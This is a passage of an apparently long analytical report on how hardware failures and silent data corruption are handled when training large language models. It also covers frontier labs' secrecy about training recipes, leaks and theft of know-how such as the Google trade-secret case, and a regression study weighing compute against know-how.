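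The learners' models are never quite identical, however, which could make the final model worse. In tests with a model of 5 billion weights, this made almost no difference. With simulated failures typical of 1.2 million chips, the average score was 69.8 on text tests, against 69.7 for a conventional run with the same failures, and 58.6 against 59.4 on tests with images. In the same simulation, eight learners spent 88 per cent of the cluster's time training. A conventional run spent 58 per cent if it could shrink to exclude broken chips, and 27 per cent if it could not. The result fits a rule proposed by Google that M learners do as well as a single run on a cluster M times smaller.

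Google used only about a thousand real chips and models of up to 9 billion weights. It also assumed that each chip causes one interruption a year. The Llama 3 figures imply about one interruption every six years per GPU, and Meta's 18-minute figure implies about one every three and a half years. At those rates, a conventional run on 1.2 million chips would lose far less time than in Google's simulation. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also relies on simulation. Its method gives each group of chips some of the other groups' data, so that the run can continue without waiting when a failure occurs. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this shortened training by 40 to 50 per cent compared with plain duplication.

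Looser coordination would also help when the chips are far apart, because learners exchange about a hundredth as much data as conventional replicas do. In the recorded discussion of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several clusters, Tootoonchian said that for another tenfold increase he would want fault tolerance designed together with the training method, to relieve his team of the burden of keeping such a large run going. He also wanted the network to handle its own faults without involving the training software. In May 2026 OpenAI released a network protocol with that aim, MRC, which it developed with Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies and which can send data around broken links. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), the company published the protocol so that the wider industry could use it.

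### How much a newcomer would lose

The formula roughly estimates how much a team loses by lacking this know-how. The table shows the effective share for three lengths of stall, assuming servers fail as often as they did in the Llama 3 run and ignoring repeated work. An hour per failure is a guess at how long a team without special tools might need to find each faulty server by hand.

| Cluster | Time between failures | 60-minute stall | 10-minute stall | 3-minute stall |
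|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPUs | about 51 hours | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10,000 GPUs | about 5 hours | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| 32,000 GPUs | 95 minutes | 37% | 89% | 97% |
| 100,000 GPUs | 30 minutes | No progress | 67% | 90% |

With a thousand GPUs, a team needs hardly any special skill to handle hardware failures. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open model with 65 billion weights, describes hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare servers, swapped one in whenever a server failed, and restarted from the latest checkpoint. Four spares for 60 servers is generous compared with ByteDance's four for 1,024. A small cluster needs proportionally more spares, but a team without the failure records to estimate how many can also just buy a few extra.

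With 10,000 GPUs, the same clumsy team would lose about a fifth of its time, which it could make up with a quarter more chips or a longer run. It could also follow ByteDance's paper, which describes the order of the checks, the rule for choosing spares and the placement of backup copies in enough detail to imitate. The paper's system, ByteRobust, has about 40,000 lines of code, but coding agents now build training engines so well that writing something similar is probably no longer a large obstacle.

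Published methods seem sufficient up to about 32,000 GPUs, where Meta still found ordinary synchronous recovery satisfactory. They are also now normal teaching material. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a course given at Argonne National Laboratory in August, covers failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts. Hardware failures are also becoming less of a problem for anyone repeating an older model, because newer chips are faster and the same training needs fewer of them. Marin's 535B run used only 768 chips and needed nobody on call, while Meta's OPT-175B, which took far less compute, broke down about three times a day on 992 older GPUs.

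Little has been published about recovering from hardware failures on clusters of 100,000 GPUs. The basic idea of recovering from other chips' memory is public. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* analysed two versions of it and reached the conclusion in its title. But Lee and colleagues consider existing methods largely unsuited to clusters of this size, and Meta's single short test is the most detailed evidence from real hardware. Google disclosed in 2025 that Gemini's training continues automatically on fewer chips after a local failure but, as Salpekar and colleagues point out, gave no further details. The companies that run the largest clusters therefore know more than they have published, though Meta's paper has narrowed the gap considerably. This evidence does not settle whether a successor to a stolen model needs that many chips in a single run.

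### What still takes people and practice

Software can remove a faulty server only if its measurements reveal the fault. Deng and colleagues added code to NCCL to record how far each piece of data had travelled. Their system detected 90 per cent of problems within 15 seconds, but it identified the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in only 60 per cent of cases. Meta's tool, which builds a graph of which chips are waiting for which others, found the right server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 faults that engineers had introduced deliberately. Each of Meta's tests used only hundreds of GPUs, and real faults are likely to be more varied.

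Diagnostic tools can also cause problems. When a ByteDance training run slowed down for no apparent reason, engineers eventually found that a hardware test had removed a limit on the GPUs' clock speed, which made some GPUs run too slowly. Tools for new chips tend to be immature, so the first groups to use a new generation depend most on experienced staff. Errors that corrupt the calculation without stopping it are even harder to handle, because every chip keeps responding and nothing triggers a recovery.

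Engineers must also judge when to intervene. In the GPT-4.5 discussion, the engineers estimated that about half of the apparent problems in the run turned out to be fine. Stopping a run across several clusters for a false alarm is expensive, and so is ignoring a real problem. A team can write down its thresholds, but ByteDance chose some of its thresholds by trial and error on its own network, and they may not suit another.

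Meta got some of this practice without the chips by writing software that imitates a cluster of 100,000 GPUs on ordinary processors. It skips the arithmetic but runs the surrounding logic, such as loading data and agreeing on which replicas are healthy. This agreement step first took 9 seconds, almost half a training step. Engineers cut it to 0.7 seconds before the cluster was ready, and it later took the same time on the real GPUs. An emulator like this would give coding agents the quick, clear feedback they need, and a newcomer could use one to find many faults that small trials miss. It can't reveal problems in the GPU code, and it would presumably have missed the problem with the power smoother, which responded to the electricity demand of 98,000 real chips.

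## Errors that raise no alarm during training

A faulty chip can keep running but produce wrong numbers without triggering an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. This can spoil training for weeks before anyone notices, whereas a chip that stops responding halts the run and is soon noticed. Error-checking codes in memory and on network links catch most flipped bits there, but they don't cover mistakes a chip makes while calculating.

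These faults are rare, but a single faulty chip can affect the whole model. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions in its Llama 3 run to such faults, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

### How one wrong gradient reaches every copy

In synchronous training, N copies of the model each compute a gradient, and the chips then average them. If one copy's gradient is wrong by an amount e, every copy receives

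(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N + e / N

All the copies then make the same wrong update, so their weights still match and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Wan and colleagues add that the averaging hides which machine the error came from.

Dividing by N makes a small error harmless, but some errors are enormous. The usual 16-bit format stores each number's size in eight exponent bits. Flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *TrainSDC*). The factor is 65,536 for j = 4 and more than 4 billion for j = 5.

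Developers limit such damage by clipping, which multiplies the whole gradient by τ/|G| whenever its length |G| exceeds a limit τ. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) report in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that if one fault makes |G| infinite, the multiplier becomes zero and erases the entire gradient. The optimiser then takes a step based only on earlier gradients. They saw this on a single GPU, but in a large run the same arithmetic would discard a step's work by thousands of chips without causing a crash.

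### Meta's seven bad servers

Salpekar and colleagues report that numerical problems interrupted a training job on about 32,000 GPUs 37 times. Automatic systems handled most other failures, but engineers often had to spend several hours to several days investigating these by hand. They traced all 37 interruptions to seven of the roughly 4,000 servers. Each faulty server stopped the run about five times on average, which suggests that the team often needed several attempts to identify it.

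In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a single expert of a 2-trillion-weight model suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They were fortunate that the damage stayed in one place, because an error that enters earlier in the calculation can spread over many weights, whose locations then don't identify the faulty server.

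Testing a suspect server is difficult because healthy chips also produce slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if the computer starts from the left and 1,010 if it starts from the right. Fast GPU software often changes the order from run to run.

Meta therefore built a deterministic version of its training program, which fixes the data and the order of every operation. This requires turning off some attention optimisations and the automatic selection of the fastest routine. Engineers run the program on one server at a time for a set number of steps and save a checkpoint. Healthy servers produce identical checkpoints, so any difference points to a fault.

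### An eight-hour hunt

A replay exposes a bad chip only if the chip repeats the error. One GPU fault at ByteDance affected only some types of number and appeared unpredictably, and engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible. Nvidia's diagnostic program caught only 70 per cent of silent corruption on ByteDance's clusters. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs, found that standard tests miss over 60 per cent. The faults depend on the data and can develop as a chip ages, so a chip that passes a test before the run can still produce errors during it.

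Wan and colleagues built a procedure for this search into their ByteRobust software. When the loss stops being a valid number, ByteRobust first runs the standard tests. Every machine then performs one training step on a small reference model with fixed weights and input, and the software compares the results bit for bit. If the results all match, and neither restarting nor reverting to older code helps, it runs a group test as a last resort.

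For example, with 24 machines numbered from 0 to 23, the software first replays the job on six groups of four consecutive machines. It then regroups the machines by their remainder after division by 6 and replays the job again. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails the first time and the group with remainder 1 fails the second time, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups. The replay uses fewer layers but splits the model across chips in the same way as the real run, because generic stress tests disturb the pattern that triggers the fault. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the fault appears in both replays. ByteRobust took 71 minutes on average to resolve an invalid loss, compared with a minute and a half for an ordinary GPU error.

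### Slow machines and hangs

One slow GPU makes every other GPU wait, so all the performance charts drop together. Meta's analysis tool adds up the time each GPU spends in shared communication. The slow one has the lowest total because it arrives last and never has to wait. ByteRobust instead compares the programs' stack traces every ten seconds and, after five rounds, removes the group of machines it has flagged most often as an outlier.

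Hangs are now the training failure whose diagnosis is best automated. Meta's tool can analyse a job on 32,000 GPUs in under five seconds. In the 2.2 per cent of tests where it failed to identify the faulty server, that server was still on its short list. But Meta tested it only on hangs. A chip that corrupts data runs as fast as the others, so a tool that looks for waiting chips won't detect it.

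### Training on chips known to be faulty

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on a healthy server and on each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption. They used deterministic software so that any difference had to come from the hardware.

When the team checked the output of each attention and feed-forward block, three servers had made no errors, while the worst had computed almost 3 per cent of its attention values incorrectly. Even so, the gradient in a single step was never off by more than 5.1 per cent. During pretraining, the faulty servers' loss curves looked identical to the healthy server's, but their weights drifted steadily away from its weights. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly.

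Different weights don't necessarily make a model worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, on these servers, its answers usually differed from those of a version trained on a healthy server by no more than reshuffling the training data would cause. But on one server, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading-comprehension test, and the finished model scored zero, against 91 per cent for the healthy version. The same server produced normal models on other tasks. Each of these models trained entirely on a faulty server, whereas a large run would average that server's errors with the work of thousands of healthy ones. The pretraining tests were also too short to show what months of drift would do.

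### Recomputing a suspect step

Altenbernd and colleagues created faults deliberately by flipping exponent bits during matrix multiplication. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did far more damage than faults in the forward pass, which makes the predictions. Their remedy is to watch R, the largest average weight update in any part of the model, and to repeat a step if

|R_t − R_{t−1}| > μ / (α √ΔG)

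Here μ is the usual change in R early in training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient's length since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity, so the test is strictest when the gradient has also jumped. They trained each model for 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps.

| Model size | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
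| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Each untreated fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps, while the check added roughly 1 per cent to the running time. The experiment was easier than real life because the researchers switched the fault off during the repeated step and chose faults with large effects. Xia and colleagues found that errors in attention's queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage, so a monitor of overall updates could miss them. Their system calculates queries and keys twice, which together with its other checks slowed models of 0.6 and 1 billion weights by between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent.

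Real faults may also look different from injected ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU's circuits in detail and found that most errors affect more than one bit. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) combined circuit simulation with 7,664 training runs and found that models tolerated rare faults, but some faults made training diverge. In many cases, the loss looked normal despite the corruption.

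### Software bugs that look like bad hardware

The same symptom can come from a chip or from the code. In one month, ByteDance's largest jobs had 62 crashes from illegal memory access. Users' code caused 41 of them and the infrastructure caused 21. Users' code also caused 5 hangs, while the infrastructure caused 21.

During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's engineers had several unsolved problems with seemingly different symptoms. One was a crash that occurred only once every hundred or thousand steps, which would have been easy to dismiss. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the real one "got the least votes", according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the recorded discussion. It was a bug in torch.sum, PyTorch's function for adding numbers. OpenAI mostly used its own kernels and fell back on PyTorch's in unusual cases, so its run reached a code path that few other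 users reached. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the effects as silent correctness failures. An engineer found the bug by reading the code, and fixing it solved all the problems.

OpenAI later had the opposite experience with a data service for ChatGPT, where one puzzling kind of crash had two causes. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) recounts that engineers ruled out bad hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. Studying individual crashes got them nowhere. They then had ChatGPT write a script to sort every crash from the past year, and two patterns appeared. One came from a single faulty machine, whose fault went undetected in several weeks of stress tests. The other came from an 18-year-old bug in a public library, which could cause a crash only during a gap of about a hundred picoseconds. The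 service handled so many errors that the bug caused more than a dozen crashes a day.

In both cases experienced engineers had at first grouped the evidence wrongly, so experience mattered less than one might expect. They succeeded by refusing to ignore a rare crash, reading code that seemed unlikely to matter and collecting better data. Coding agents can already do much of the reading and sorting, and Claude did similar work when it diagnosed Anthropic's crashing jobs. But ChatGPT's explanations for the strange crashes had been no better than the engineers' own, and people, not an AI, decided to examine the whole population.

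### What remains a matter of practice

Engineers are quickly writing down and automating this know-how. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes AEGIS, which uses a lightweight check to spot possible corruption during training and a stricter one to confirm it. In 35 million GPU-hours of real use, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs while slowing training by 0.86 per cent. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies bit-for-bit comparison to debugging production runs, and course slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) recommend a bit-exact test after each code update.

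Judging which oddities deserve an investigation is harder to automate. One of OpenAI's engineers compared it to "reading tea leaves". Loss spikes, for example, can have different causes. DeepSeek traced those in V4's training to outliers in the expert layers, while Ma and colleagues produced some with faulty chips alone. Repeating the same steps from a checkpoint on other machines helps to tell the two apart, because only a spike caused by a flaw in the model should recur, but someone still has to decide whether a spike justifies stopping the run.

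### How often a smaller cluster would have the problem

The published rates are close enough for a rough estimate. AEGIS found one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. The Llama 3 figures give one per 3.5 million, and Meta's later job had about one per 1.5 million. The table applies this range to H100s running as efficiently as they did in Olmo 3's pretraining.

| Training | GPU-hours | Expected incidents |
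|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model | 1.4 million | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| A model with V4-Pro's pretraining compute (about 10²⁵ FLOP) | 7 million | 2 to 5 |
| A model with ten times as much | 74 million | 21 to 48 |

These figures count only the corruption that engineers noticed. The expected number of incidents for a given model depends on total chip-hours, so using a smaller cluster for longer doesn't reduce it, but does make each incident cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, eight hours of searching costs $16,000 with 1,000 GPUs idle and $1.6 million with 100,000. A team with 125 servers can also replay a test on every server, or go back to a checkpoint and replace the suspect servers.

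A follower repeating an older model can therefore manage with published tests and some patience. It can also rent servers that a cloud company has already screened, as Ma and colleagues' cloud company did. A group that has to run its own cluster in secret would need to screen its servers itself. Software bugs depend less on the number of chips than on how unusual the code is, so a follower that keeps to well-used parts of PyTorch and Megatron-LM avoids many of them. It loses that protection once it needs new kernels for a new design, even on a few hundred chips.

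## Secrecy at the leading labs and the ways knowledge leaks

The companies that run the largest clusters and have already debugged new designs could spare everyone else much of this work by publishing what they know. They used to publish a good deal. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and architecture and the share of training text that came from each source, although the company did not release the weights. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the architecture, hardware, compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune in March 2023 that competition was the main reason, and that safety would matter more as models became more capable of harm.

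### What the companies publish in 2026

The other leading American labs now do much the same. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, the developers of several of the most compute-intensive systems no longer disclose their training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration. A summary of the index by Fudan University names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and adds that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without training code.

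Anthropic discloses little about how it trains its models, which is typical of the leading labs. In describing the architecture and training method of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic writes that it pretrained the model on large, diverse datasets and then did substantial post-training to make it a good assistant. For Fable 5, it called the training data a "proprietary mix" of web text, other datasets and synthetic data. DeepSeek's description of V4's data is more detailed, though it is only two paragraphs long.

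The long documents published with these models are mostly about testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports evaluations of the model's capabilities and risks, while a newsletter article, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, lists its size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Rivals can use such a card to learn what level of performance to aim for, but it reveals very little about how to reach it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that when Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic also tried to stop rivals from using it for work that could help train frontier models.

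The law has forced labs to disclose a little more. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that since January 2026 California has required developers to post summaries of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have posted theirs. These summaries still fall far short of the data proportions and filtering rules that someone copying a model would need.

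*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40, and companies were most secretive about training data, compute, and how people use their models. Some of the fall is an artefact, because the team made several indicators harder to satisfy (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) and added secretive companies such as xAI. Only about a third of the indicators concern the data, compute and other resources that go into a model. Among companies in both editions, Google lost 6 points, Anthropic 5 and OpenAI 14, while Meta and Mistral, both known for open-weight models, lost 29 and 37. A clearer sign of growing secrecy is that AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but withheld the figure a year later.

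### Open weights with a closed recipe

Publishing weights and publishing a recipe are separate decisions, and developers have made them in every combination.

| | Much of the recipe published | Little of the recipe published |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | Olmo 3, Marin's models | Llama 4 |
| Weights withheld | GPT-3 | GPT-4, Claude Opus 5 |

Whether a model's weights can be downloaded is a poor guide to how much an outsider can learn about its training. DeepSeek's V4 falls somewhere between Olmo 3 and Llama 4 in how much its developer has disclosed. In the transparency index, the three most influential developers of open-weight models (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged only 30, below the average for all companies.

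In spring 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its own cloud, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, did not publish the weights of GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to a need for revenue. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, but only about $100 million into Zhipu and MiniMax. Writing in the Taipei Times, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke added that Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public and had shareholders to satisfy, and that charging for its best models offered Alibaba a way out of a price war. ByteDance had always kept its models closed.

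This was a loss for followers, because Qwen models accounted for more than half of the world's downloads of open models, and researchers used them more than any others as a starting point for their own. Alibaba had never published the data behind them, though. Followers may lose more indirectly, since a company that gives a model away wants people to understand and use it, while one that sells access has little reason to explain how it works.

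Later that April, DeepSeek instead published V4's weights along with its long report. ChinaTalk had predicted that even a spectacular V4 would not change the other companies' finances, and Thorbecke expected Chinese laboratories to mix open and closed releases. In late 2026, their releases were roughly such a mix. DeepSeek published another technical report in September, on V4.1-Flash, and in December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was one of the open-weight models closest to the frontier. Followers had fewer companies to learn from than a year earlier, though these still included some of the best.

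### Job changes, conversation and products

Staff who change employers take their know-how with them, including what their old lab kept secret, what nobody wrote down, and what they learned through practice. TechNode, citing a Chinese newspaper, reported that at least five core researchers had left DeepSeek since mid-2025, from areas including base models and reasoning. Even one person who ran the experiments on a base model can tell a new employer which ones to skip. Companies can do little about this in California, where the law voids most agreements not to join a competitor. Former employees must still keep trade secrets, but proving what someone remembered is much harder than searching a laptop for files.

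Some of these people's knowledge is less useful elsewhere. The Wire China quotes a recruiter's message to Linwei Ding, a Google engineer then looking for work in China. The recruiter wrote that a company's technical department had worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well to another firm, because Google builds most of its own infrastructure. The spread of common tools such as PyTorch and Megatron-LM should make it easier for engineers from other laboratories to adapt to a new employer.

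Less detail leaks through conversation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that people gossiped about methods at San Francisco parties and that a visitor could read secrets through office windows. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, writes that researchers at frontier companies occasionally tell him things that sound like important leaks. People can easily pass on an idea that fits in a sentence this way, such as adding a gate to a feed-forward block, but not a data pipeline with thousands of thresholds.

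Leaks of this kind are not inevitable. Aschenbrenner gives the example of quantitative trading firms, which manage to keep their secrets even though, according to insiders he spoke to, an hour's talk with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage.

A company also gives away information by selling its product. The best-dated example is OpenAI's work on reasoning models. By November 2023 the company had a project called Q\*, known to outsiders mainly through rumour. It released o1-preview ten months later, showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and DeepSeek released R1 with a description of its method about four months after that. The secret therefore lasted about 14 months, mostly before the launch. Customers can also use a model's answers to train another model, which is called distillation. Shlegeris expects products to reveal less in future as companies sell finished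 applications, such as coding agents, in which users cannot always tell what the model itself is doing.

### Fourteen thousand pages from Google

In the best-documented theft of AI know-how, a Google employee named Ding took internal documents rather than model weights. He joined the company in 2019 and worked on the software that links thousands of chips into one computer. From May 2022 he copied text and screenshots from internal pages into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. By the following spring he had taken more than 1,200 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

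According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen trade secrets covered the design of Google's accelerators and a custom network card, the software through which chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Much of this is the kind of know-how that keeps large clusters running.

Google took a year and a half to notice the uploads. A Google security employee testified that copying and pasting had removed the author names and folder locations that the company's monitoring software looked for. In early December 2023 an investigator asked Ding about some of the uploads, had him sign a statement that he had deleted them, and closed the case. Google discovered the other uploads only after someone told the company that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing, where he claimed on a slide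 to be one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build such a computing platform.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). At an earlier hearing, the judge had said he could hardly infer what Ding intended in April 2023 from his dealings that autumn (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). He let the theft counts stand but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

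Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the State Department sanctioned his start-up and four entities connected with the incubator that had funded it (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). By then Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

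The case shows how easily documents can leave a very well-defended company, but it is much weaker evidence of their value to a recipient. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it "very implausible" that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate Google's system or even parts of it. He was working for Ding's side, but his claim fits the experience of DeepSeek's readers, who also have a detailed description and still have to write and debug much of the software. Experienced engineers could still probably have used the files to choose between designs.

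Ding was also an unusually easy thief to notice because he advertised his knowledge on stage. An intelligence service would not do that, so the cases that reach court are likely to involve careless thieves.

### How much there is to steal

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that methods would soon be a bigger prize than chips. He estimated that better algorithms were making compute about half an order of magnitude more productive each year, or roughly three times. While laboratories published their work, everyone shared these gains. Once they stopped, he thought, the gains would stay with whoever made them, and American laboratories would by default get years ahead. On his figures, a lead of m months in methods is worth

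compute advantage = 10^(0.5 × m / 12)

Two years would therefore be worth ten times as much compute, and four years a hundred times. He estimated that American export controls perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, so he found it odd that the United States guarded chips so much more carefully than ideas.

His other reason was that labs would soon run out of text to train on and would then need a new approach, such as reinforcement learning or synthetic data. A rival without that approach could not catch up by buying more chips. He believed companies could protect such a breakthrough, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know exactly how to implement it, and the company could vet and monitor them.

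Shlegeris's estimate of what insiders know is much lower. In 2026 he estimated that access to one company's current private information would help him about as much as seeing all public and semi-public information about AI, including rumours, 2.5 months early. The median answer from the company staff he had asked was similar. He does not think the companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. He also suspects that there are fewer important secrets than there used to be, and an employee usually knows only those of one company.

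The 2.5 months can't be put directly into Aschenbrenner's formula, which would convert them to only 1.3 times the compute. Shlegeris was judging how useful information is for making AI safe, and for that purpose he considers architecture and algorithms the least important part of what insiders know. He gives data mixtures as an example of a company secret that doesn't matter much, but they matter a great deal to someone trying to train a model. He also talks to frontier researchers all the time, which few outsiders do, and he deliberately leaves out the advantage of having the newest models to work with. For a group of engineers with no such contacts, the information gap is probably longer than 2.5 months.

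His argument about open-weight models carries over better, though it has weaknesses. He concedes that distillation makes their developers' methods look better than they are. One reader objected that open models concentrate on coding and similar tasks and are much further behind elsewhere, which is consistent with V4's poor results on unpublished tests. The same reader accepted that the companies have few secrets, but attributed most of their lead to compute. Another reader pointed out that an outsider would learn less from reading all of a laboratory's internal documents than from running experiments there, which fits Hugging Face's view that training is learned by doing.

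Before Shlegeris cited open models as evidence, Aschenbrenner had written that they were good in 2024 because the basic methods dated from the years when everyone published. He expected the gap between open models and those of the leading labs to widen unless the new secrets leaked at once. It has not steadily widened since then. The labs may have had few secrets, or they may have kept them badly, and the size of the gap alone can't show which. The evidence on reasoning models favours a third explanation, that rivals worked the method out for themselves. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek learned it from stolen documents, and it would be strange for MiniMax and Zhipu to use so much compute on experiments if they already had the answers.

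On current evidence, Aschenbrenner was right that a new approach would matter enormously but wrong about how long one country could keep it to itself. Years of exclusive progress would have been equivalent to having ten or a hundred times the compute, but the largest known secret of the period lasted 14 months.

### Which secrets last

Secrecy protects big ideas least. Once a product shows that an idea works, a capable competitor may need only a few months to find its own version. Small tricks probably don't stay secret any longer, because people can explain them in a conversation and remember them when they change jobs.

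Data mixtures, filtering rules and records of failed experiments are safer. Customers can't see them, a thief can't read them off the weights, and they are too detailed to pass on in casual conversation. Even developers of open-weight models usually withhold them. Such secrets can last until the lab replaces the model or the data, which may take a year or more. But keeping them secret mainly forces outsiders to run the experiments themselves, which they can do with enough chips. Marin, for example, found its own data mixture by training a thousand small models.

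Secrecy matters least for skills that engineers learn through practice. Even if a lab published every document it has, its engineers would still be better than its readers at judging a strange loss curve.

Secrecy mainly delays groups chasing the frontier, because most of the secrets behind an old result are no longer secret by the time another group tries to repeat it. That delay could grow. Shlegeris expects competition to shrink the insiders' advantage in the near term, because it forces companies to release models soon after finishing them, but he expects the advantage to grow if AI greatly speeds up research at one company. A company confident of its lead could keep its best models in-house, and its staff might gossip less. Rivals would then lose the kind of clue that led them to reasoning models, and each month of delay would put them further behind. If methods improved at twice the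 pace Aschenbrenner assumed, a secret kept for 14 months would be equivalent to having about 15 times as much compute, instead of about 4 times.

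## How much of the lead is know-how and how much is compute

How much open recipes and AI agents help followers depends on why they are behind. Removing the know-how barrier would change a great deal if better methods explain most of the leading labs' lead, but little if those labs are ahead mainly because they have more chips. A group with a tenth of the leaders' chips, for example, would still be behind after learning a secret method that had the same effect as quadrupling its compute.

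### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the contributions of know-how and compute separately. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They attributed the differences in score to compute, improvements in method shared across the field, the company that trained the model, and factors specific to each model.

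The score y is a fraction between 0 and 1, and gains become harder near the top, so the researchers worked with its log-odds:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

They estimated β at 0.79. By this equation, a model that scores 50 per cent would have scored about 69 per cent if its developer had used ten times as much compute. The period term takes one of three values, depending on the release date. The company term compares each major developer with small ones, and the model term is the remainder. A simple formula turns any of these effects into the extra compute that would have raised the score equally:

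equivalent compute = 10^(effect / β)

The effect for the latest period is 0.69, so the methods everyone shared by then were worth about 7.5 times as much compute as those of the earliest period.

The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent, and the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 per cent. The table breaks down this rise of 54.4 percentage points.

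| Cause | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared improvements in method | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. The researchers attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to compute. The negative figure means that GPT-4.5 scored worse than expected for a model with so much compute.

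Methods mattered much more for small models. The compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Some companies used their compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. By this measure, know-how has done a great deal to lower the barrier to reaching a fixed level of performance but rather little to advance the frontier.

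### What the company effect includes

In this study, "secret sauce" includes a company's training data and any stronger models its models learned from, as well as the skill of its engineers. Nvidia and Microsoft were the most efficient developers, at about 61 times the level of the small developers. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B model by cutting down a larger model and retraining the result on the larger model's outputs. The study's figure for Minitron corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens of training, so it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on synthetic text. Much of the 61-fold difference may therefore be compute used on other models.

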